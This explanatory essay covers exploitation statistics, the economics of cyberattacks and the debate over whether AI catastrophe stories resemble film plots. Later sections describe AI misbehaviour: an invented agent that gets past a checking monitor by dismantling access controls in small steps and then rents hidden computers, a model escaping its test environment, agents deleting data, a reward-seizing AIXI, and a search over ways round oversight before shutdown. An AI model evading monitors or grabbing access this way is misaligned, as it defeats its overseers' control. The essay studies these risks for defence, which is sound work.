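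*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, lists 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4 percent of the vulnerabilities published in the same period, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. The ratio fell because researchers published many more vulnerabilities. The number of newly exploited flaws rose slightly, from an average of 442 per half-year in 2025.

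Defenders have less time to react to the flaws that attackers do use. According to VulnCheck, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 percent. About 200 flaws were added to the list of exploited flaws within 31 days of publication, which VulnCheck describes as steady compared with 2024 and 2025.

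These patterns are regular enough to help defenders choose what to fix. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each vulnerability. In the Cyentia study, fixing every flaw that scored at least 0.1 would have covered 80 percent of the exploited flaws, and half of the flaws fixed would have been ones that attackers used. The scores leave a lot of uncertainty, but using them is much better than treating every flaw as equally urgent.

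### Why an attack that works may not pay

An attack can be technically easy and still lose money. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users come to no harm although so many have terrible passwords. They argue that a criminal who attacks people in bulk needs to make a profit on average, and can't tell in advance who the easy victims are.

Suppose a woman has $100 in a bank account and uses her dog's name as the password. This looks like an easy $100. But suppose that only 1 percent of customers use their dog's name, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of people, and that it can discover the bank username for 1 percent. If these are independent, the attack opens

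0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 account in a million.

Anyone else who tries the same trick will get into the same accounts. If 100 criminals try it, each can expect to make about $1 for every million customers he attacks. The woman with the bad password is safe because too few other people share her habit, and because finding her would cost more than a criminal would make from her account.

An attack tree gives a different impression because it starts with one target, whose owner has to worry about the easiest way in. Florêncio and Herley's criminal will take money from anyone, so his income depends on how well the whole population defends itself. He may also ignore a workable attack because another is easier. For example, researchers found a way to use stolen European bank cards without the PIN, but thieves had little reason to copy it while shops in Europe accepted American cards that didn't need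 one.

Choosing victims individually is expensive too. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley distinguishes attacks whose costs barely rise with the number of victims, such as mass spam, from those that take effort for each person, such as an email written after researching its recipient. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover his costs. He must find some sign that is

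(1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500

times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures for mammograms in which a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. Doctors also have decades of data, while a criminal has to find many victims before he can learn what they have in common.

A thief who gets into a bank account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley thinks this kind of theft is limited by how many mules thieves can recruit, rather than by how many passwords they can steal.

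Florêncio and Herley say that their model leaves out attackers who want a particular victim or who are motivated by something other than money, such as revenge or fame. It therefore does not cover attacks like the one on the Natanz centrifuges. The model explains why a bank customer can ignore most of the attacks that researchers describe, but an organisation with determined enemies needs to assess its risk differently.

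### When it pays to go further

Allodi and Etalle give a simple account of tailored attacks, which an attacker engineers for one target or a small set of targets. Their example is an industrial control system, such as one that runs a power grid. The attacker can often get into the operator's office computers with a commodified attack. To shut off the power, the attacker then has to explore the network, find a way into the control systems and prepare something that works on them. The people who attacked Ukraine's power grid spent many months exploring the network.

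Let V be the value to the attacker of all the damage he could do, and a the share of it that he gets from the office computers alone. The two stages cost C₁ and C₂. The second succeeds with probability p and takes time t, and d measures how quickly a delayed result loses value for him. Allodi and Etalle assume that the first stage always works. His expected profit is then

- aV − C₁ if he stops after the first stage
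- aV − C₁ + p(1 − a)V·e^(−dt) − C₂ if he goes on.

Going on is the better choice when the extra gain is larger than the extra cost:

p(1 − a)V·e^(−dt) > C₂.

In their simulation V is 1,000, p is 0.8, C₁ is 100, C₂ is 200 and d is 0.8. Suppose also that a is 0.2, so the office computers provide a fifth of the total value. The attacker makes 100 by stopping. If the second stage took no time, going on would add 640 − 200 = 440. After a delay of two time units the 640 has shrunk to about 129, which is less than the stage costs. The break-even point is

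t = ln(640/200)/0.8 ≈ 1.45.

Other attackers have different limits:

| Attacker | d | C₂ | Longest second stage worth starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, with expensive labour | 0.8 | 200 | 1.45 |
| Patient, with expensive labour | 0.1 | 200 | 11.6 |
| Impatient, with cheap labour | 0.8 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Patient, with cheap labour | 0.1 | 20 | 34.7 |

The same elaborate plot can therefore be a waste of time for one attacker and worthwhile for another. Activists who want publicity before a vote in parliament can't wait a year, but an intelligence agency may be able to, and it may already have exploits for the control system, which also lowers C₂.

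The share a matters too. With the original costs, once the first stage provides three quarters of the value, the second isn't worth starting even if it takes no time. For example, a gang that can get what it wants by locking the office computers and demanding a ransom has no reason to learn how a power station works.

The model uses invented numbers and leaves out the risk of being caught. It also doesn't cover an attacker who prefers a modest attack that will probably succeed to a spectacular one that will probably fail. But it identifies the facts a planner needs when someone describes an elaborate plot: how long the difficult part takes, what it costs, and whether an easier attack would already satisfy the attacker.

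### The attacks researchers study

The attacks that experts study can be very different from the ones that happen, as research on fooling machine-learning systems shows. A researcher who has a copy of such a system can calculate its gradient, which shows how small changes to an input alter the output, and then make the changes that do most to produce a wrong answer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for attacks of this kind and found none (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023).

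They also examined web pages from a security company's detector for phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and in the others they checked, the researchers found tricks that had been familiar for decades. This is useful evidence about ordinary phishing, but the sample leaves out any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate.

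The same researchers looked at a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few attempts as possible. Both the winners and the third-placed team relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Academic papers usually measure the effort behind such an attack by counting attempts, which leaves out the attacker's working hours. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

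Later work suggests the same thing but doesn't settle the question. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that academics carried out some of them with no malicious purpose. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for the claim. Apruzzese and colleagues end their 2023 presentation by admitting that they can't prove it yet.

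### What the counts miss

All these counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Symantec's software recorded an attack only if it matched a pattern the company already knew. It was therefore much less likely to record a careful spy who writes new code for one victim than a criminal who sends the same code to millions. Herley points out that attacks on millions of people are very hard to hide. The finding that mass attackers reuse a few exploits is fairly reliable, but it is less certain that tailored attacks are rare.

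Changes in reporting also affect the numbers. VulnCheck links much of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to companies that began cataloguing flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for running websites. Attackers were presumably exploiting some of these flaws before anyone listed them.

The number of attacks is a poor measure of harm, since Stuxnet would barely change a count that included two million routine attacks. Criminals also sometimes use zero-days. Of the vulnerabilities that VulnCheck linked to ransomware in 2025, 56 percent were discovered because attackers were already using them, so some gangs evidently do more than wait for exploit kits.

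The more serious objection is that past frequencies describe past attackers, who faced the costs of their time. Allodi and colleagues treat the attacker who uses every flaw as the special case of their model where a new exploit costs nothing. Their model would therefore predict a change in behaviour if exploits became much cheaper.

### Attackers who use AI

AI could be that change. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. By Anthropic's account, the attackers targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing exploits and sorting stolen data, while people made the main decisions.

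Some security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic did not publish technical traces, such as the internet addresses used in the attacks, that would have let other companies check the story against their own records. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up its findings, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is Anthropic's estimate about its own product, and it measures a share of the work, not the money saved.

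Even an unreliable assistant could make more attacks worthwhile, though. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the second stage in Allodi and Etalle's model from 200 to 20 but also halves its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4. The longest second stage worth starting for the impatient attacker still rises from 1.45 to about 3.5 time units. Greater speed alone can also make a stage worthwhile. One that takes two time units isn't worth starting at the original cost, but it is if AI can finish it in one.

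Cheaper labour also weakens Herley's argument about choosing victims. If an attack costs a tenth as much, a criminal can break even with one success in 200 instead of one in 20, so the sign he looks for needs to be only 50 times as common among profitable victims as among other people, instead of 500 times. He still has to turn access into money, and AI doesn't obviously make it easier to recruit money mules. Spies don't have this problem because they want the information itself. Espionage may therefore be one of the first areas where cheap labour leads to more tailored attacks.

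The 2026 figures don't yet show attackers using a much wider range of flaws. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities published in 2025, and the number of new vulnerabilities with an exploit rose 16.5 percent from the year before. According to CIO Dive, AI generated much of the additional exploit code, but a lot of it didn't work. VulnCheck reported that attackers were known to have exploited 14 (1.3 percent) of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI tools. The shorter time to exploitation could be due to cheaper exploits or to changes in which products attackers target.

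However, these figures count flaws, and AI might have more effect on the number of victims. GTG-1002 reportedly targeted many organisations with mostly familiar tools. If an attacker used AI to break into ten times as many organisations through a flaw that had already been exploited, the share of flaws exploited would not change.

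## The charge that AI failure stories are movie plots

People chose the targets in the GTG-1002 campaign and used Claude as a tool. In the stories that worry alignment researchers, the AI system itself is the attacker. Critics often compare those stories to films. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) described human extinction by a superintelligent AI as a well-known Hollywood plotline. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the comparison in more detail in an August 2024 essay in Understanding AI, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*.

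Lee objects that these stories simplify events the way films do. In the film *The Imitation Game*, about six mathematicians break the German codes after Alan Turing has an insight in a bar. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park and spent months refining their methods. But Lee thinks it silly to dismiss the stories for sounding like science fiction, because self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago.

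### Lee's three simplifications

The first is a single moment that changes everything. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one still, until the latest version far exceeds human intelligence, perhaps within days. Lee replies that AI already helps to build AI, and nothing so sudden has happened. In Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, he counted more than 30 places where the company had used earlier Llama models to filter or write training data. Yet the number of people credited grew from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. Lee expects AI to do more and more of the work, with no clear moment when it takes over. He thinks productivity wouldn't jump even if there were one, because AI would already be doing most of the work.

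A reader answered under the essay that self-improvement becomes the main force only once AI has replaced people at the last few bottlenecks. Some simple arithmetic supports the reader. Suppose AI does its share of a project 100 times as fast as people would. If that share is a, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/100).

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of the whole project |
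|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Going from 95 to 100 percent makes the project about six times faster, even though AI was already doing nearly all the work, so Lee's last step doesn't follow. His stronger point is that building an AI system involves large data centres and months of training. If a tenth of the project is waiting that nobody can shorten, even the cleverest AI can't make the project go more than ten times as fast.

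Some failure stories don't need a decisive moment. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) describes how humanity could lose control either quickly, through a rogue AI, or by gradual disempowerment. Lee's objection applies only to the fast version.

His second simplification is that only one system matters. Bostrom expected the first superintelligent AI to become a "singleton", a single entity that controls the world. Lee points out that AI companies run many separate copies of each model for their customers. He expects this to continue, because the world has far more computing power than one copy could use efficiently. A person who plays chess against the best software will lose, but the match is much fairer if she has chess software of her own. Lee argues that people could likewise ask their own AI systems how to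 stop one that was trying to take over.

But both sides in chess have the same pieces, and a real attacker may have an advantage. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence (ASI), notes that a fairly simple offensive technology can be very hard to defend against, as nuclear weapons are. A defender whose AI is as good as the attacker's may still be unable to stop a new disease. Copies of one model are also poor checks on each other, because they all share any flaw from training.

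The third simplification is giving machines human ambitions. Lee acknowledges that some writers, such as Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, imagine billions of AI systems, rather than one, gaining wealth and power, but he thinks they picture those systems as people, with human greed. Berens, in *AIs are genies*, similarly calls the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films alien invasion stories with machines in place of aliens.

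Lee's counterexample is the software that drives Waymo's cars. It will cross a double yellow line to get round a parked vehicle, but it doesn't pick its customers or set the fares, and its memory resets after every ride. He expects an AI scientist to have similarly narrow powers. It might tell its user that an experiment would go faster if they hacked into someone else's data centre, but there would be no reason to let it do the hacking.

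Later events have weakened that example. In July 2026 an OpenAI model taking a hacking test escaped its isolated environment and broke into another company. OpenAI had not intended this, but developers also give agents wide powers on purpose. Raghavan and Schneier (2026) write in *AIs as Modern Genies* that agents now use real accounts to send email, deploy code and move money.

Lee had considered the argument that this would happen, which the writer Gwern Branwen made in 2016 when he claimed that AI systems that act for themselves would outcompete those that wait for human approval. Lee answered that people can delegate the tactics and keep the strategy, as a passenger does when she chooses where the car should go. He added that a clever AI should be able to explain its advice, as Turing explained his methods to colleagues and superiors. Lee's answer describes well how a sensible user would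 behave, but it doesn't show that a company would keep doing so while a rival gained ground by letting its AI decide more.

A failure story can also work without human ambitions. Raghavan and Schneier compare AI agents to genies, which grant wishes exactly as worded. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and so did his food and his daughter. An agent told to cut costs might cancel an essential emergency service without greed or malice. Lee is right that greed is an unnecessary assumption, but the harm can happen without it. However, cancelling a service is much less than taking over the world, and someone who predicts a takeover still has to explain how an AI would get from one to the other.

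### What Schneier says about AI

Schneier, who invented the term "movie-plot threat", wrote in 2018 that he regarded fear of AI more as a mirror of our own society than as a sign of the future. In May 2023 he nonetheless signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Surprised by the headlines, he wrote within days in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don’t think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had signed because he thought AI belonged in the same group as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he considered worth taking seriously but not worth panicking over. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

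He gave a reason for staying calm: "I think we’ll see any new security risks coming long before they get here." He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects merely annoying machines to appear first, then machines somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than the truly dangerous ones, which would come long after.

Schneier had been telling an AI failure story of his own since 2021. As Dark Reading's *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022) reports it, AI systems find and exploit loopholes in any set of rules, including tax law, possibly without anyone noticing. He stressed that the story requires no sudden leap to superintelligence, no androids and no evil intent. It therefore avoided two of Lee's three simplifications, the decisive moment and the human ambitions, two years before Lee described them.

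In 2025 Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everybody. On the book's website, he calls the book sober and readable, mentions "the very real risks of AI", and says that "Both skeptics and believers need to understand the authors' arguments." His endorsement recommends the book without agreeing with its title, so someone who still thought extinction unlikely could have written the same endorsement.

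His own writing in that period is mostly about other dangers. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) presents AI as a possible tool of either oppression or empowerment. In July 2026, Schneier and Sanders called the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "society's greatest risk", in a piece listed in Schneier's *Essays in the Category "AI and Large Language Models"* (2026).

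In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable, a newly released Anthropic model, as a dangerous munition. Schneier objected in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) that the problem was the general growth of AI capabilities rather than any one model. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes his estimate that other leading models were at most a few months behind. His argument has the same form as the one about subways and buses, since blocking one model achieves little if an equally capable one is about to appear.

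He has since written a good deal about AI systems that do things nobody wanted. His examples with Raghavan include an agent that deleted a company's database and its backups, and one that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. In an August 2026 speech, later adapted for the essay "AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World" (Schneier, 2026), he recalled calling AI hacking "mostly still science fiction, but not stupid science fiction". He now says it has started to happen. So he takes misaligned behaviour seriously, but attributes it to machines following instructions too literally rather than wanting power.

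His expectation that people would see new risks coming has held up fairly well so far. The agents of 2026 could count as Brooks's annoying machines, and they have changed some minds. DT Next's *Loss of control* covers AI as a threat to human existence, a subject it had considered premature until that summer's hacking incidents. But early warnings help only if people act on them, and Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* complains that AI companies are waiting for a disaster before they coordinate. It also repeats the film comparison, arguing that the OpenAI incident attracted attention because it suited science-fiction themes and that a catastrophe caused by people using AI is more likely.

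Nielsen doubts that the warnings will always come in time. He quotes Admiral William Leahy, who, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The example shows that an expert's experience with earlier, weaker versions of a technology can mislead him, though one example doesn't show that sudden jumps are common.

### Too specific, too simple, or no mechanism

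Critics who compare an AI failure story to a movie plot may mean that it is too specific, that it is too simple, or that it leaves out how the disaster happens. These are separate faults, and correcting one can make another worse.

Schneier complained that stories about terrorist plots were too specific, meaning that they contained details the disaster didn't require. By the conjunction rule, each such detail can only make a story less likely. Lee makes almost the opposite complaint about AI failure stories, that they are too simple. "An AI becomes superintelligent and takes over" has hardly any details and leaves out the engineers, the competing systems and the months of training. Like an attack tree with a missing step, it makes the attack look too easy.

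The complaint about mechanism is that nobody has said how an AI would do it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of the AI industry, pressed this point in 2023, and Richards and colleagues developed it in the same year. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, then ask how it could wipe out humanity. When one species has driven another to extinction, they say, it has done so in one of three ways. They look for an AI version of each:

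- **Competition for resources.** AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. A superintelligence would probably see that it needed them. It could do without them only if machines had taken over everything from mining to laying internet cables.
- **Hunting.** AI can't physically hunt people. It could kill very large numbers if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that work without human control.
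- **Changing the environment.** AI uses energy, but people decide how many data centres and power stations to build.

Richards and colleagues call each of these conditions a checkpoint, a development that people could notice and stop. They conclude that research on the risk should continue, but that extinction by AI shouldn't be a global priority while it competes with existing harms for money and attention. Schneier's critique also starts from the premise that budgets are limited.

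The checkpoints are a useful list of things to watch, but they have gaps. An AI could persuade people to build the power stations or deploy the weapons for it. Richards and colleagues anticipate this and recommend teaching people to resist manipulation, much as companies train staff to recognise phishing. But phishing still works on some people, so this is a weak barrier to rely on. The idea that an AI would protect the people it depends on also holds only if the AI plans sensibly. A flawed system might not, and Richards and colleagues themselves say that flawed AI is more likely than superintelligence to cause a nuclear accident. A disaster could also kill millions even if there were no automated economy to sustain the AI afterwards.

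An author who explains how AI could cause a catastrophe soon draws complaints about the details. Suppose she writes only that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. Critics ask how, so she adds a laboratory, a virus and a deceived employee, and other critics say it sounds like a film.

Nielsen shows how such an argument develops. He starts with a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI to design a deadly virus and help release it. A sceptic says that developers will train the system to refuse. Nielsen replies that others can remove such safeguards cheaply, and cites researchers who did it to an existing model for a few hundred dollars. The sceptic then doubts that anyone wants to end the world. Nielsen points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, whose leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse and attacked people with the nerve gas sarin.

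This exchange makes the story longer but not less likely. The cult was already in the story, and Aum Shinrikyo is evidence that such cults exist rather than another step. An author can also answer "how?" with several alternatives. If an AI could get past an obstacle in three independent ways, each with a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. In an attack tree, these would be branches under an OR. Under the conjunction rule, the story becomes less likely only when the author adds something else that has to happen, such as the deceived employee working at one particular laboratory.

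Nielsen thinks the choice of story has misled people on both sides. The most familiar story has an AI escaping human control. Many people are used to technology that somebody controls, so they find this hard to believe and dismiss the whole danger. Nielsen thinks the danger is the power that ASI would give to whoever used it, whether a cult, an army or the ASI itself. He doesn't claim that a rogue AI is impossible, but he objects to treating it as the only route to disaster, because people who doubt that story then think they have reason to dismiss the others.

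He is right about that, but all his routes start from the assumption that ASI exists and can act in the physical world. Someone who doubts that researchers will ever build such a system can object to every story he tells, including the one about the cult. Nielsen also grants the sceptics that writing on the subject is often alarmist and may "confuse narratively plausible fiction with fact". But he complains that many of them look for a small hole in an argument that would justify dismissing it.

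### Forecasts, illustrations and counterexamples

A small hole in a failure story matters more for some purposes than for others. People use these stories to forecast what will happen, to illustrate a danger, or to show that a safety plan has a gap. The same story can serve all three purposes, and the film comparison affects each differently.

In one invented story, a company has an AI agent that maintains its software. Under the safety plan, a second AI system checks every change the agent makes and blocks any that looks dangerous. Training has left the agent caring more about finishing its tasks than about following rules, and the company's access controls slow it down. One Sunday in March, it starts to remove them in ten small changes, one a day. Each looks like routine tidying, so the checker approves all ten. The agent can then reach the company's payment system, and it rents computers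 that nobody else knows about.

All three complaints apply to this story if it is read as a forecast. Nobody has any reason to predict that it would happen on a Sunday or involve ten changes instead of nine, and the accounts department might notice the rental bill. A better forecast would drop the details and estimate how often agents will evade their checks in any way. Tests and incident records may help with estimates of milder failures, but there is much less evidence about the worst outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity.

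An illustration doesn't have to be likely. The story shows a reader who has never thought about it what evading a check might look like, and the detail about Sunday makes it easier to picture. But the reader may mistake a clear picture for evidence. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don’t work 100%* (2026) writes that several scenarios could lead to human extinction, "as is made clear" by published analyses. One of these is a fictional account of the next few years, which can illustrate how such a scenario might happen but can't establish that it would.

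The story is much stronger as a counterexample. The plan assumes that if every change is safe, the result is safe. The story describes ten changes that are harmless separately and dangerous together, so the assumption is false. The Sunday detail doesn't matter, because the plan would fail in the same way on any other day. The complaint about mechanism still fully applies. If the checker compares each change with everything the agent did that month, the trick may not work, and then the story hasn't shown a gap. It also matters if the story leaves out an obstacle that is part of the plan, such as a person who has to approve any change to the access controls.

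Schneier's test for a movie-plot defence also applies to each possible fix. Forbidding the agent to work on Sundays would help against this story and almost no other. Having the checker regularly compare the whole system with an earlier version would catch the small changes whether there were ten or forty, and whatever their purpose.

A counterexample refutes the claim that the checker stops every dangerous change, but not the claim that it stops most of them. To judge the second claim, the company needs to forecast how often an agent would try something like this and how much harm that would do.

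A story's purpose can also change as people repeat it. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI-enabled drone had orders to destroy missile sites. Its operator kept stopping it from attacking them, so it attacked the operator. News outlets reported a rogue military AI. The next day the Air Force explained that the story was a thought experiment. The news was false, but the story was still a reasonable counterexample, because it showed what might go wrong if a drone's only goal is to destroy targets and a person can veto its attacks.

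### Two scenarios from 2025

The best-known recent failure stories differ in how much their authors ask readers to believe. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he thought it was taking unacceptable risks, wrote it with four co-authors. It describes AI development almost month by month and, according to Prospect, lets readers choose between two endings. In the bad one, people ignore a warning about misalignment, an AI kills most of humanity with a bioweapon, and armed drones kill the survivors.

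That sounds much like a film, and the dates make it as specific as any of Schneier's examples. But the authors didn't claim that all of it would probably happen. They have explained that 2027 was the most likely year in their estimates for the arrival of such powerful AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and every other year less, considers 2027 the most likely year but still thinks there is an 80 percent chance that such AI won't arrive that year.

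The details did make it possible to check the story. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, graded its predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on measurable quantities had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted, and that most of the other predictions were on track. These are respectable results for a forecast in a fast-moving field, though the forecasters were grading their own work. The results are little evidence about the ending, because the predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, while the ending depends on what an AI would want and how much people would let it control.

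People might not hand over that control quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. It cites a list of about 50 tools that use machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, including some for assessing criminals. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. But armies in an arms race may adopt AI faster than courts do, so this is stronger evidence about ordinary institutions than about military drones.

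In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a predicted outcome more than for any particular plot. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their central claim, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". The claim includes no company, year or weapon. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first of the book's three sections sets out the basic argument. A later section tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes from its developer. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one way the disaster could happen, and don't expect events to follow it. They think an opponent much cleverer than people would find some way to win, even if nobody can say how.

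So a critic who finds a hole in the Sable story has refuted only an illustration, not the general argument. Critics of the general argument complain that it has too little detail, not too much. Neil Chilson, whom Jacob (2026) quotes, objects that the alignment problem turns into "a tautology about how all intelligent systems must behave", when it ought to be a hypothesis about particular kinds of AI. Kraus (2025) treats the argument as unproven in a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Nobody can directly test a prediction about every superintelligence built with anything like current methods until one exists, and if the book is right, it will then be too late to learn from the result. People can still use weaker systems to test some of the argument's premises, such as the claim that training doesn't reliably produce the goals a developer wants.

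*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Currier, 2025) quotes the Guardian's reviewer, who pointed out that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity no later than 2010. The reviewer added that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger, "and still be right". Such a record is a good reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's confidence, because readers have to take a forecaster's judgment partly on trust. But a gap he finds in a safety plan still deserves attention, because other people can check whether it is there.

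## Whether an intelligent adversary makes AI failure stories different

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a much cleverer opponent would find some way to win, showing that one failure story is unlikely does little to show that people are safe. The argument has four steps:

1. A misaligned AI system that was more capable than its overseers would search for whatever path was open to it.
2. The overseers can't list all those paths, or say how much each would cost the system.
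3. The low probability of each story therefore says little about the probability that some path works.
4. So a story doesn't have to be likely to count against a safety plan.

Some invented numbers show how the third step works. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways round a safety plan, and each has a 1 percent chance of being open, independently of the others. A story about any one of them has at most a 1 percent chance of coming true. A system that picks one way at random also has a 1 percent chance of success. But a system that can check all 1,000 will find an open one with probability

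1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

So a disaster can be nearly certain even though every story about it is improbable. But the example assumes a lot: that a system is searching, that it can check many paths before anyone stops it, and that the paths don't all depend on the same few steps.

### Security mindset

Yudkowsky took much of this argument from computer security, and from Schneier in particular. Schneier uses the term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how somebody could make a thing fail. One of his examples is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by post. Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a customer wrote on the card.

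Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), a fictional conversation between a security professional and a philanthropist. The security professional imagines a program that accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, that is only one input in 10²³⁰⁰. Even if the program received a billion random inputs a second, it would almost certainly not fail before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input and send it straight away.

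She then says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Optimization here means any process that selects strongly for a particular result, so the argument doesn't need an AI that hates anyone. Yudkowsky's article *AI safety mindset*, on the alignment website Arbital, gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal, which nobody could run on a real computer. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking over the signal itself. AIXI would still be working as designed, because it pursues only reward.

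Yudkowsky also borrows a distinction from logic to explain why security is harder than ordinary engineering:

- **Engineering:** there is a design d such that d works.
- **Security:** there is a design d such that, for every attack a that the opponent can think of, a fails against d.

Unlike a bridge designer, who can stop after finding one design that stays up, a security designer has to worry about every attack. A design that has survived a thousand attacks may still fail against the next one.

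Imagining attacks and blocking them one by one, which Yudkowsky calls "ordinary paranoia", can't meet the second requirement. A programmer who fears that a thief will read a file of passwords might encrypt the file and hide the key somewhere else. He could hide seven keys in seven places, but a thief who has found a way to read two of them can probably read the rest. Storing only a hash of each password is better. A hash is a scrambled version that the computer can compare with what a user types but can't easily turn back into the password. A thief who reads the whole file still can't log in unless he guesses a weak password, so the programmer's main defence no longer depends on knowing how a thief might reach the file.

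Yudkowsky wants AI developers to think in the same way. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve itself very fast overnight, while nobody was watching, he answered that developers shouldn't have to guess. He said they could build a system that measures its own improvement and suspends itself after a fixed amount until a programmer has checked it, so the speed wouldn't matter. He also prefers listing the methods a system may use to listing those it may not, because people can only forbid what they have thought of.

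### Terrorists adapt too

Schneier already assumes an opponent who looks for whatever is left undefended when he warns of displacement, so an AI's adaptiveness doesn't exempt AI failure stories from his critique. Adaptiveness is a reason to prefer defences that help whatever the story over patching the stories one at a time, just as it is a reason not to rely on guarding one stadium. MIRI and Schneier give nearly the same advice on this point.

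The example of the 1,000 paths shows how much the choice of defence can matter. One developer closes 500 paths completely. Another finds a general measure that cuts every path's chance of being open from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. The last column of the table is for a system that can check only 50 paths before somebody stops it, and that skips paths it can see are closed.

| Defence | Chance of success if the system checks every path | Chance of success if it checks 50 |
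|---|---|---|
| None | 99.996% | 39% |
| Close 500 paths | 99.3% | 39% |
| General measure | 9.5% | 0.5% |

Closing half the paths achieves almost nothing. Stopping the search early does much more, which is a reason to fund monitoring, as Schneier would fund investigators. The general measure, which cuts every risk a hundredfold, does best, but it is difficult to achieve, and a developer who could do it would have solved most of the problem.

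AI systems could still differ from terrorists in how well they search. A system that could work on a plan for months using few resources might find elaborate attacks worthwhile when a human gang would not. But it would also have to weigh the risk that overseers would notice a failed attempt and retrain it or shut it down. How many paths it could check before that happened depends on how well it avoids notice, as well as how well it finds paths.

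### The chess comparison

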